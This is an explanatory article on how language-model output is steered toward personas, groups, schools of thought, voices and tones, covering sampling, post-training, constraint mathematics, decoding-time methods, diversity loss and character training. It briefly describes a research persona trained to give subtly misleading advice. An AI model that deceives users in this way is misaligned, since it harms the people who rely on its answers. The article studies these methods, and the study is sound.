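# Steering Language Model Text Toward a Persona, Group, School of Thought or Style

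## How a language model comes to write in a particular manner

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. It can produce an essay, a reply to a question or one side of a conversation by repeating this step. Developers train these models on a very wide range of human writing, so a model can write like a Victorian essayist, a follower of Freud or an angry customer. But most models the public uses write by default in the courteous, orderly manner of an AI assistant. Anyone who wants a different manner has to add a constraint, which here means anything that raises the probability of some texts and lowers that of others.

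### From probabilities to text

Models handle text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for Claude, the company's family of models. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the opening "So long and thanks for" assigns the next word a probability of .44 for "all", .33 for "the", .15 for "your" and .08 for "that". The program then draws one word at random in proportion to these probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the word to the text and computes new probabilities for the next one.

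Suppose the draw gives "all". In the same example "the" now has a probability of .77, so the chance of getting "all the" is .44 × .77, or about .34. Multiplying in this way along a whole reply gives the probability of the reply:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

A model's output distribution is the full set of these probabilities, one for every text it could write in reply to a given prompt.

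A setting called temperature changes how adventurous the draw is. The model first computes a raw score for each word (1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for the four words above), and the program divides every score by the temperature τ before turning the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

With τ at 1 and only these four words to choose from, the probabilities are those already given. At 0.5, "all" rises to .59 and "that" drops to .02. At 0.1, "all" has a probability of .95 and the text becomes nearly deterministic, while at 10 all four words fall between .23 and .27. Neither extreme is very useful. Jurafsky and Martin explain that always taking the top word gives generic, repetitive prose, and that even plain sampling at τ = 1 picks rare words often enough to produce some weird sentences.

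Temperature never changes how the words rank by probability, though, so "All" is the most likely word at every temperature. Temperature can make a text more or less predictable, but it cannot by itself single out a Freudian answer or a gloomy one.

### Why a base model has many voices

The probabilities come from pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training. The training program runs the model on real text and, for each token, computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. With the probabilities above, the penalty is 0.82 if the next word is "all" and 2.53 if it is "that". The program then adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the average penalty.

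The training text is mostly web pages, with more carefully chosen material added. One public collection, the Pile, holds 825 gigabytes of web text, academic articles, patents, books, film subtitles and chat. Another, Dolma, contains three trillion tokens and includes social media. This stage of training produces a base model.

Nobody tells a base model who wrote a text, but predicting the next word well depends a good deal on who is writing and on what the people in the text know and want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from a base model of Claude. In the story, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job, and does not know that he has been pursuing the same job for months. The story ends with David giving her a lukewarm reference. To complete a story like this, the model needs some representation of what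 Linda believes and what David wants. The same is true of a forum thread, where each participant has a style and an agenda.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put the idea into a formula. Let *c* be the text so far, *u* the next utterance, and *z* the unseen speaker together with his or her beliefs, goals and mood. Then

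$$p(u\mid c)=\int p(u\mid c,z)\,p(z\mid c)\,dz$$

A language model continues a text as if it had picked a speaker who might plausibly have produced the text so far, then written what that speaker would go on to write. Millions of speakers could have produced an opening such as "I think that", but very few could have produced three pages of a particular person's life story, so the continuation of those pages keeps to one voice.

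The formula describes human writing, and a base model matches it only as far as its training text is representative. Jurafsky and Martin note that authors from the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of the usual training text. So a base model can write in many voices, but presumably does some much better than others.

### Why an assistant has one

A base model is awkward to use. It may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer, because the web contains lists of questions. Developers therefore put it through post-training, which usually has two parts. In the first, the model trains on instructions paired with good responses, under the same next-token penalty as before. In the second, judges, usually people, compare two candidate replies and mark the one they prefer, and the training program rewards the model for producing replies like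 the preferred ones.

Both parts of this training make the model write more like a single speaker. The example answers all show a helpful assistant, and the comparisons reward whatever manner the raters like in an assistant. Kang and colleagues add that developers want this because a product should respond predictably and in a consistent "voice". In their formula, the personality in *z* no longer depends much on *c*. Marks and colleagues describe the process as selecting and refining one character, "the Assistant", from the many that the model learned to simulate, though they are unsure how complete that account is.

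Developers train some of a model's character deliberately. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* quotes Anthropic's announcement that Claude 3 (2024) was its first model to go through "character training", a stage meant to instil traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness.

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, had base models and their post-trained versions continue human-written openings at matched length. The openings came from news stories, college essays, fiction, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. Pangram, the most reliable of the AI-text detectors they used, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations and 9.2% of the base ones. GPTZero, another detector, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. They had filtered out garbled base-model output beforehand, so the low figures apply only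 to base models' coherent output. Even so, the gap is wide enough that most of what people recognise as "AI writing" probably comes from post-training, and rather little from machine generation itself.

Unless asked for another persona, a model writes as its default assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) located this persona as a region among the model's internal numbers. The default has drawbacks for anyone who wants a different speaker, because post-training reduces the variety of a model's text. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) also found that post-trained models predict people's responses in psychology experiments less well than their base models do, and that the gap has grown in newer generations.

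The default manner of a commercial chatbot comes partly from training and partly from a system prompt, a text that sets the model's role and tone. The company that runs the chatbot normally places this prompt before whatever the user types, without showing it to the user. The system prompt for Claude Opus 4 runs to 1,700 words, by Jurafsky and Martin's count, and includes an instruction to stay "natural, warm, and empathetic" in emotional conversations. Because the prompt is written in ordinary English, the company can revise it quickly without retraining the model.

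### Where a further constraint can enter

*Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, a survey by Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), sorts the methods by the point at which they intervene. There are four such points for controlling the manner of writing.

- The prompt: a user or developer describes the speaker, gives an instruction or supplies a sample of writing to continue.
- The weights: a developer fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples in the desired manner.
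- The activations: a program alters the internal numbers that the model computes while it writes, and leaves the weights alone.
- The sampling: a program changes the probabilities just before each draw, for instance with a classifier that scores half-written sentences for gloom and favours the words that would add to it.

Not everyone has access to all four points. Changing the weights or activations requires a copy of the model, and for most commercial models only the company has one. The company can also restrict the last point. For example, Anthropic tells developers who use Claude Fable 5.2 to leave out temperature and two related sampling settings, and the service rejects requests that supply the opening words of the model's reply. Outsiders are therefore left mainly with the prompt.

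### Five things to aim at

"Make it sound like someone else" covers several different requests, and people who study them do not always keep them apart.

A persona is a stable bundle of views, voice and tone that a model's text displays. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) defines it by what persists across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually with friends still has a single persona, because their values stay the same while their style changes with the situation. A school of thought is a set of connected doctrines that its followers share, such as psychoanalysis or supply-side economics. A subpopulation is a group of people who share a trait, such as age, country or party, but otherwise differ. An individual voice is the habits of wording, rhythm and attention that mark one person's writing. Emotional tone is the mood a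 text conveys, whatever its subject.

Suppose the question is why people put off work that they know they have to do. These answers are invented, one for each target:

| Target | Answer |
|---|---|
| Persona: a retired ship's engineer with no patience for theory | "At sea you fixed the pump the day it knocked, or you swam. Ashore nothing floods, so people sit and look at it." |
| School of thought: psychoanalysis | "The delay protects them. Nobody can judge an essay that does not exist, and the judge they fear is a parent whose verdicts they now pass on themselves." |
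| Subpopulation: first-year university students | In three separate runs: "My phone, honestly." "I work nights, so when would I do it?" "I don't. I start the day I get it." |
| Individual voice: Samuel Johnson | "He that dreads to begin will never want employment in preparing; and the day appointed for labour he consumes in resolving to be diligent tomorrow." |
| Emotional tone: gloom | "They are tired. The work will be there in the morning, and so will the tiredness, and nobody else is going to do it." |

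Opinions vary within a group, and a good imitation of the group has to reproduce that variation, so the students need three answers. The engineer should be the same man every time. People can easily confuse the two cases when they list a few traits ("female, 34, Ohio, nurse") and treat the output as one particular person. Kang and colleagues point out that such a list fits many people, so two runs that each fill in further details will probably contradict each other. They don't count this as a model error, since each run has drawn a different member of the group.

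A model's text can reveal which persona it was assigned. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a classifier predicted which of 43 assigned personas a model had used to write a post or comment. It was right 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% for random guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from subject matter (a nurse posts about nursing), so the result is stronger evidence that models adopt an assigned persona than that they adopt it in any depth.

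Voice is narrower than persona. The sentence in the table uses only Johnson's balanced clauses. A Johnson persona would also need his Toryism, religion and temper.

Liang and colleagues treat this kind of control as separate from what a model knows. In their view, the constraint governs how the text presents the facts and leaves the facts unchanged. That fits the gloomy and Johnsonian answers fairly well, but not the psychoanalytic answer, which gives the reader different information because it names a different cause for the delay than the engineer does.

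A single text can match several targets at once. A consoling letter in Freud's style that traces a patient's delay to fear of his father matches the school of thought, the individual voice and the tone, and it would also pass as the work of a Viennese physician of 1910. But a text can easily match one target and miss another. An argument that dreams mean nothing could be written in Freud's style without reflecting his views, and a numbered list in the default assistant's style could reflect his views by explaining the delay as repression. The argument would pass a test of wording but fail a test of doctrine, and the list would do the opposite, so a claim that a constraint "worked" means little unless it names the intended target.

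Any such constraint raises two questions. The first is how well it hits its target and what else in the text changes with it. The second is who relies on the text and what they know about how it was produced, since the same words can be harmless in one use and deceptive in another. A page of imitation Johnson is harmless when it is labelled as an imitation, but it is a forgery when a dealer sells it as a lost essay. Answers from three hundred simulated students may help a researcher draft a questionnaire, but a newspaper that printed them as a poll would deceive its readers.

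## What it means to impose a constraint on generated text

A prompt, a round of fine-tuning and a classifier at the sampling stage are very different interventions, but each leaves the model with a new output distribution, and one formula describes the change. Let $a(x)$ be the probability that the original model gives to a text $x$. A constraint multiplies it by a weight $w(x)$, which is zero or positive:

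$$p(x)=\frac{a(x)\,w(x)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{x'}a(x')\,w(x')$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Tripling a text's weight triples its odds relative to any text whose weight stays the same.

This formula can describe any shift among texts that the model could already write, since anyone who knows both distributions can compute the weights afterwards as $p(x)/a(x)$. It therefore doesn't rule much out. The methods differ in whether somebody chose the weights. A developer who filters out swear words chooses them, while someone who adds "write like Freud" to a prompt or alters the model's activations gets whatever weights result from the model's training.

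### Hard and soft weights

Suppose a man asks a model why he dreamt of falling, and the model has only four possible answers: the stage of sleep he was in (probability 0.40), stress (0.30), a repressed wish (0.20) and a childhood conflict (0.10). The last two are psychoanalytic explanations, so he gets a psychoanalytic answer 30% of the time.

A hard constraint uses only the weights 0 and 1. If the two psychoanalytic answers have a weight of 1 and the others have a weight of 0, $Z$ is 0.30. The probability of the repressed wish rises to 0.20/0.30, or 2/3, and that of the childhood conflict rises to 1/3. A soft constraint uses other weights, so the answers it disfavours become rarer but still appear.

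Soft weights often come from a classifier, through Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{text}\mid\text{attribute})=\frac{P(\text{attribute}\mid\text{text})\,P(\text{text})}{P(\text{attribute})}$$

$P(\text{text})$ is the original model, and the weight is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a given text has the attribute. Suppose the classifier's estimates that the four answers are psychoanalytic are 0.05, 0.20, 0.95 and 0.90. Multiplying these by the original probabilities gives 0.02, 0.06, 0.19 and 0.09, which add up to 0.36. Dividing each product by 0.36 gives the new probabilities, 0.06, 0.17, 0.53 and 0.25, so the man gets a psychoanalytic answer 78% of the time.

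Nobody asked for 78%, though. It follows from how sure the classifier happens to be.

### The smallest change that meets a target

Often people know what share of the texts should have some feature and don't care about the weights. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, worked out which weights produce the desired share. Their example is a model that must always write about sport and must mention a female character in half of its texts. A reader can check the sport requirement on a single text but needs the whole collection to check how many texts mention a female character.

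Countless distributions would meet such a target. Khalifa and colleagues choose the one closest to the original model, and they measure closeness by KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,a)=\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{a(x)}$$

This is the average logarithm of the ratio of each text's new probability to its old one, taken over texts drawn from the new distribution. It is zero when the distribution has not changed and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

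Let $\phi(x)$ be a score for the feature in question, here 1 for a psychoanalytic answer and 0 for any other. When the target share lies strictly between 0 and 1, the distribution that meets it with the smallest KL divergence is

$$p(x)=\frac{a(x)\,e^{\lambda\phi(x)}}{Z}$$

where λ is a single number, raised or lowered until the average of φ hits the target. For a yes-or-no feature there is a direct formula for it, which Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out. If the share starts at $A$ and has to become μ,

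$$\lambda=\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}+\ln\frac{1-A}{A}$$

To take the psychoanalytic share from 30% to 80%, λ must be ln 4 + ln 2.33, or 2.23, and $e^{\lambda}$ is 9.33. Multiplying the two psychoanalytic answers by 9.33 gives 1.867 and 0.933. Together with the untouched 0.40 and 0.30, they add up to 3.5, and dividing by 3.5 gives the middle column:

| | Original | 80% psychoanalytic | Only psychoanalytic |
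|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep stage | 0.40 | 0.114 | 0 |
| Stress | 0.30 | 0.086 | 0 |
| Repressed wish | 0.20 | 0.533 | 0.667 |
| Childhood conflict | 0.10 | 0.267 | 0.333 |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.53 nats | 1.20 nats |
| Entropy | 1.85 bits | 1.65 bits | 0.92 bits |

As λ grows without limit, the soft constraint approaches the hard constraint in the last column. Raising the share of text that meets the constraint from 80% to 100% adds more divergence from the original model than raising it from 30% to 80%.

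Entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$, measures variety. Raising 2 to that power gives the number of equally likely answers that would be just as unpredictable, which is 3.6 for the original model, 3.1 at 80% and 1.9 under the hard constraint. Entropy and KL divergence measure different things, and a constraint can increase variety. If the target were 50%, entropy would rise to 1.95 bits, because the original model gave more probability to sleep and stress and the constraint would make the probabilities more even.

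The share that a given λ produces depends on the share the model starts with. By Dymetman's formula, reaching a share of 90% takes a λ of about 4.4 for a model that starts at 10%, and about 2.2 for one that starts at 50%. Two developers who apply the same λ to different models can therefore end up with quite different slants.

The constraint changes how often the model gives a psychoanalytic answer, but the relative probabilities within each group of answers stay the same. The repressed wish is twice as likely as the childhood conflict in all three columns, and the ratio of sleep stage to stress is 4 to 3 in every column where they are possible.

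Ordinary fine-tuning does not guarantee this. Suppose the training examples all happen to mention repressed wishes, and the fine-tuned model ends up with probabilities of 0.114, 0.086, 0.80 and 0. It meets the 80% target exactly, but it has moved 0.86 nats from the original when 0.53 would have been enough. Its entropy is 0.92 bits, and it no longer mentions childhood conflict, even though the constraint did not require removing it. A check that only counts psychoanalytic answers would not detect any of these problems.

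A real model can produce far too many texts to list, so Khalifa and colleagues drew a large sample from the original model, weighted each text by $e^{\lambda\phi(x)}$, and adjusted λ until the weighted average met the target. This defines the ideal distribution but doesn't provide a way to draw texts from it, so they trained a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to approximate it.

### Applying the weights one token at a time

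The simplest way to draw from a hard-constrained distribution is to let the model write, discard any text that breaks the rule and try again. If 30% of the model's texts are psychoanalytic, this takes 3.33 drafts on average. The natural logarithm of 3.33 is 1.20, the KL divergence in the last column. For any hard constraint, the divergence is the logarithm of the average number of drafts needed, so an attribute that appears in one text out of a thousand takes a thousand drafts on average and has a divergence of 6.9 nats.

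Between 2019 and 2021, researchers built several decoding-time methods, which avoid the waste by adjusting probabilities as the model writes. These methods are now mostly of historical interest. One of them, FUDGE, adds a small classifier that predicts from an unfinished text whether the finished one will have the attribute. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) describes FUDGE as Bayes' rule applied at every token.

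Suppose the four answers about the dream begin "Your brain was drifting off" (sleep stage), "You are under stress", "You have buried a wish" and "Your father still frightens you" (childhood conflict). FUDGE would then work as follows.

1. The model computes the probabilities of the first word. "You" gets 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, and "Your" gets 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50.
2. The classifier estimates how likely each opening is to end in a psychoanalytic answer. After "You" the chance is 0.20/0.50 = 0.40, and after "Your" it is 0.10/0.50 = 0.20.
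3. The program multiplies the two sets of numbers, which gives 0.20 and 0.10, and rescales them to 2/3 and 1/3.
4. It draws a word and repeats the procedure. After "You", the word "are" can only lead to stress and scores 0, so the program is certain to pick "have".

The man hears about a repressed wish two-thirds of the time and about his father one-third of the time, as the hard constraint requires.

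That depends on a perfect forecast. If the classifier could judge only the words already written, it would not distinguish "You" from "Your", so each would keep its probability of 0.50, and the program would block the unwanted answers one word later. Every answer would still be psychoanalytic, but the wish and the conflict would each come up half the time instead of in the 2-to-1 proportion. The error arises because the program rescales the probabilities at each word, whereas the formula rescales them once over whole texts.

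The other methods of the period differ mainly in where the weights come from:

- PPLM, the oldest of them, shifts the model's activations at each step in the direction that a classifier favours, as *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) describes it.
- GeDi uses a second language model, trained on labelled text, and compares how likely each next token is with the desired label and with its opposite.
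- DExperts uses two extra models, one trained on text that has the attribute and one on text that lacks it. It promotes the tokens that the "expert" favours more than the "anti-expert" does. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) notes the price, which is that both extra models have to run at every step.
- Language model arithmetic, from 2023, generalises this to weighted sums and differences of several models.

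*PoEM* (2026) is a current relative of that last approach. It starts from a reference model and several further models $\pi_k$, each with its own strength $\alpha_k$, and computes the next token's probability, up to rescaling, from

$$\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid h_t)+\sum_k \alpha_k\big[\log \pi_k(y_t\mid h_t)-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid h_t)\big]$$

where $h_t$ is the text so far. The paper is open about the gap that the dream example exposed: applying this token by token generally does not give the same distribution as applying it to whole responses.

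The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) lists several such methods that replace the simple classifier with a reward model, a program trained to score text. They all have to adjust the probabilities of individual tokens, which outsiders cannot do with most commercial models. People mostly use prompts, or generate several drafts and keep the best. Developers with access to the weights train the model.

### Rewards as weights

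The reward stage of post-training looks like a different kind of thing altogether. Mathematically it is the same. Developers usually reward the model for high-scoring text while penalising it for moving away from the model it started as, so the quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,a)$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward and β sets how heavily distance counts. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why the best possible distribution for this objective is

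$$p(x)=\frac{a(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}$$

This is the earlier formula with $r/\beta$ in place of $\lambda\phi$. If psychoanalytic answers get a reward of 1, other answers get 0, and $\beta$ is 0.45, the formula gives the 80% column.

Without the penalty, the model should put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would be a problem even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because nobody would want a model that can only write the single best text.

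Even with the penalty, a strong reward narrows the distribution as well as shifting it, because real rewards are graded. Suppose judges score the repressed wish 1.0, the childhood conflict 0.9, and the other two answers 0. At a β of 0.1, the wish has a probability of 0.84 and the conflict 0.16, so the wish's lead has grown from 2 to 1 to more than 5 to 1. At a β of 0.02, the lead is nearly 300 to 1, so the model almost never gives the conflict as its answer, even though the judges rated it almost as highly as the wish.

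Judges may also have a taste for the obvious. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour familiar-sounding text and that this "typicality bias" enters the reward. They model the reward as true quality plus α times the logarithm of the text's probability under the base model. Among equally good answers, the best distribution is then

$$p(x)\propto a(x)^{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

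If γ is 2, the probability of the sleep stage answer rises from 0.40 to 0.53 and that of childhood conflict falls from 0.10 to 0.03, although nobody asked for a slant. The effect is like lowering the temperature, but on whole answers. To test for the bias, *Verbalized Sampling* used 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had marked equally correct, and estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Raters therefore found the more predictable response more helpful. But predictable text may be clearer as well as more familiar, and the estimates don't separate the two.

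All of this concerns the distribution that training aims at, but training can also miss it. Dymetman gives a small example with three symbols and texts three symbols long, where a text is valid if its first and last symbols match. He trained a model that can see only one symbol back, so it can't check the rule directly. As the reward grew, the model learned to repeat the same symbol. At a λ of 5, three repetitive texts had 97% of the probability, and at 10 a single text had 97%. The ideal distribution gives about 49% to the six valid texts that don't repeat one symbol throughout. Large language models can see much further back, but Dymetman's argument still applies. Learning one acceptable text by heart is much easier than spreading probability correctly over all of them, so a strong enough reward will tend to produce the former.

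### How much variety post-training removes

The theory predicts that post-trained models should produce less varied text than base models. In *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, Mohammadi (2024) made an early comparison using the base and chat versions of Llama 2, a small model from Meta. He had each version invent 100 customers and their product reviews, continue the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times, and write the background of a startup's chief executive. The chat version spread its probability over fewer tokens, and its outputs fell into tight clusters. When he pushed a continuation off its usual course, it drifted back.

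Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss to specific stages of training. They used Olmo 3, whose developers publish a copy of the model from every stage, and collected 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks. They measured variety mainly by the average distance in meaning between answers to the same prompt. The "Think" models, which learned to reason step by step, lost 62% of the base model's variety in the first stage, when they learned to imitate example answers. Later stages hardly changed that. The "Instruct" models lost 38% in the imitation stage, another 23% when they learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and 5% in the final reward stage. The Think models ended with 38% of the original variety and the Instruct models with 34%.

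Models that went straight from the base model to reward training kept 93%. The biggest single loss came from imitation, and Karouzos and colleagues suspect this is because the Think examples came from only two other models. A narrow set of examples seems to do at least as much damage as a strong reward. But this experiment rewarded things like correct mathematics and working code, so the result is weaker evidence about training on human taste.

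Some of the loss is also welcome, because part of the lost variety came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked at correct answers alone, only 38% of the drop in variety remained on a test of short programming problems, compared with 83% on a test of following precise instructions. Stories lost 63% of their variety by one measure, yet an AI judge preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The narrowing is easy to overlook. In the Think models' stories, variety of wording rose sharply while variety of meaning fell by more than half.

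Models from different companies also give similar responses. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and scored how similar the responses were in meaning, where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two models from the same company produced the same nine words. Jiang and colleagues worry that people who read a lot of such similar text will come to think and write more alike.

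Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that a similarity of 0.8 is less alarming than it sounds. The comparison figure in *Artificial Hivemind*, between 0.1 and 0.2, came from responses to unrelated requests. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Responses in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is much smaller than it first looked.

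Schaeffer and colleagues accept that models concentrate on favourites. In their sample of 750 metaphors for time, from 15 newer models, 80.5% involved a river. But the metaphor is very old, and nobody knows how often people would use it. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they didn't use them. Until someone has that comparison, the Olmo figures are better evidence, since they compare each model with its own base model.

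### Getting some of it back

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that no change made while the model is generating text can restore the lost variety by itself. Their evidence is thin, because the only such change they tested was switching off the model's step-by-step reasoning, which did not help. *Verbalized Sampling* reports better results from a prompt that asks for, say, five jokes about coffee together with the probability of each. The idea is that the single most likely joke is always the same, while the most likely list of five contains five different jokes. In creative writing, this prompt raised variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of an ordinary request and recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety.

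The probabilities may not help much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking for all the answers and found it about equal or slightly worse. Human ratings of jokes in *Verbalized Sampling* are consistent with that finding. On a four-point scale of variety, an ordinary request scored 1.83, a request for a list 2.93, and the full method 3.01. For poems, the probabilities did seem to help, with scores of 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39.

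Schaeffer and colleagues got more variety by changing only the wording of the request. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images lowered the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly, so the prompt mostly reweighted ideas the models already had, spreading the responses more evenly over them.

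A prompt can only elicit behaviour that the model can still produce after training, though. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning three models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism versus collectivism. The questions described everyday decisions with two possible actions, one for each side. Before this fine-tuning, the models would argue either side when told to. Early in training, they began to choose the trained side on nearly every new question. Later, they also stopped obeying instructions to take the other side, including on topics that the training had not covered. This also happened in free-form answers, but later in training.

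The models failed mostly because they could no longer tell which of the two actions matched the view they had been told to take, not because they refused. When Dierking and colleagues briefly trained one of the models to match actions to views, its ability to take either side rose from near zero to over 90%, and it largely kept its trained default. The training questions resembled the test instructions, which may explain part of the recovery. Still, the result suggests that the other view had become hard to reach rather than being lost.

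Developers can also build variety into the training itself. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to give different good answers in response to different "mode" markers in the prompt. Dierking and colleagues instead let a developer state how often each view should appear, then look for the best-rewarded model that stays close to those shares. As in the dream example, the solution changes how often each view appears but keeps the reward-trained proportions within each view. They have tried a practical version in two small experiments. It moved the mix of views on one cultural question closer to the stated shares while a reward pushed the model toward one side of another cultural question.

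## Imposing a persona by fine-tuning or by steering activations

Besides prompting a model, a developer who has a copy of it can fine-tune it, so that it keeps the new manner in every later conversation, or steer its activations while it writes.

### Fine-tuning on examples

Suppose a developer wants the model from the dream example to answer like a psychoanalyst. She collects questions with answers in that manner, and a training program works through them in small batches. For each token of an answer, it computes the same penalty as in pretraining. It then works out how the average penalty $L$ would change if each weight $w$ were slightly larger, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the penalty:

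$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

In a simplified example of one training step, each of the four answers about the dream is a single token, with probabilities of 0.40 (sleep stage), 0.30 (stress), 0.20 (repressed wish) and 0.10 (childhood conflict). If the training example gives the repressed wish, the penalty is −ln 0.20, or 1.61. The slope of the penalty with respect to each answer's raw score is the answer's probability, minus 1 for the answer in the example, so the slopes are 0.40, 0.30, −0.80 and 0.10. With a step size of 0.5, the scores change by −0.20, −0.15, +0.40 and −0.05. The probability of the repressed wish rises to 0.30, and the penalty falls to 1.19.

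The childhood conflict falls from 0.100 to 0.097, although it is just as psychoanalytic. In a real model, all the scores depend on the same billions of weights, so an update that favours one answer also shifts others that the model represents similarly. This lets a model learn a general manner from particular examples, but it also causes unintended side effects in fine-tuning.

Updating every weight takes a lot of memory, and so does storing a full copy of the model for each persona. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids both by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. A model keeps its weights in large tables called matrices. For a matrix $W$, LoRA computes with

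$$W'=W+\frac{s}{r}\,BA$$

where $B$ is a tall, narrow matrix with $r$ columns, $A$ is a short, wide one with $r$ rows, and $s$ is a fixed scaling number. The number $r$ is called the rank. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, has matrices with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights each. At rank 64, $B$ and $A$ have 4,096 × 64 weights each, which makes 524,288 together, or 3.1% of the original number. At rank 8 the share is 0.4%. The product $BA$ has the same size as $W$ but can express only a limited range of changes, and for a change of manner that is often enough.

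### Training a character

Sample texts mix a speaker's manner with their format and subject matter. A model trained on a hundred columns by one grumpy journalist may learn the column format and the focus on city politics along with the grumpiness, because nothing in the training separates them. Character training instead starts from a description of the speaker. AI companies had been doing this privately for some time before Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published an open version in *Open Character Training*. They gave 11 personas, including a sarcastic, a poetic and a malicious one, to three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

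Their method has three stages. They first write a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements. One statement for the humorous persona, for instance, is about bringing some levity to serious topics.

In the second stage, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The model in training answers the same prompts in its ordinary manner. Each prompt now has an in-character reply $y^+$ and a plain reply $y^-$, and a technique called direct preference optimisation trains on the pair with the penalty

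$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+)}{a(y^+)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y^-)}{a(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $a$ is the model before training, π is the model in training, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The penalty falls as the in-character reply gains probability relative to the plain one. The model therefore learns from the difference between two answers to the same question, and their shared subject matter largely cancels out.

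In the third stage, the model writes its own training material in character. It answers ten prompts about itself a thousand times each (one asks for a long Wikipedia-style biography) and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. It then trains on these 12,000 texts. The nonchalant Llama wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI", and two sarcastic copies discussed paint drying in great detail. Maiya and colleagues used LoRA at rank 64 for both training stages.

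To test whether the character had changed, Maiya and colleagues told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without revealing its choice. A judge model then guessed the choice from the reply. Repeating this 25,000 times gave a ranking of about 150 traits. Before training, the three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44. Training on the "loving" constitution, one page of statements, raised it to 0.87, giving the three models much the same character.

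The trained characters were also hard to remove. When Maiya and colleagues told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their true selves, models given a persona by a system prompt often reverted to the generic assistant, while the trained personas held up best on average. In a harder test, the original model wrote the first reply and the trained model had to continue after "Tell me more". A classifier that recognised the personas scored 0.95 on Llama's continuations, where 1 is perfect, but 0.79 when training had stopped after the second stage, so the self-written material seems to matter a good deal.

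GLM 4.5 Air, used as a judge, rated the trained Llama more coherent than the prompted one in 89% of comparisons and more coherent than a steered one in 78%. It had also written the in-character replies used for training, so its ratings may be biased toward its own style. Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss of general ability except in the malicious persona, whose constitution calls for subtly misleading advice. That is mostly right, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to about 47.5% with two benevolent personas.

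### Steering activations

A model passes each token through a stack of layers, 28 of them in Qwen2.5-7B. Between layers, it represents the token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Each layer takes this list as input and adds an adjustment to each number. Steering changes these activations.

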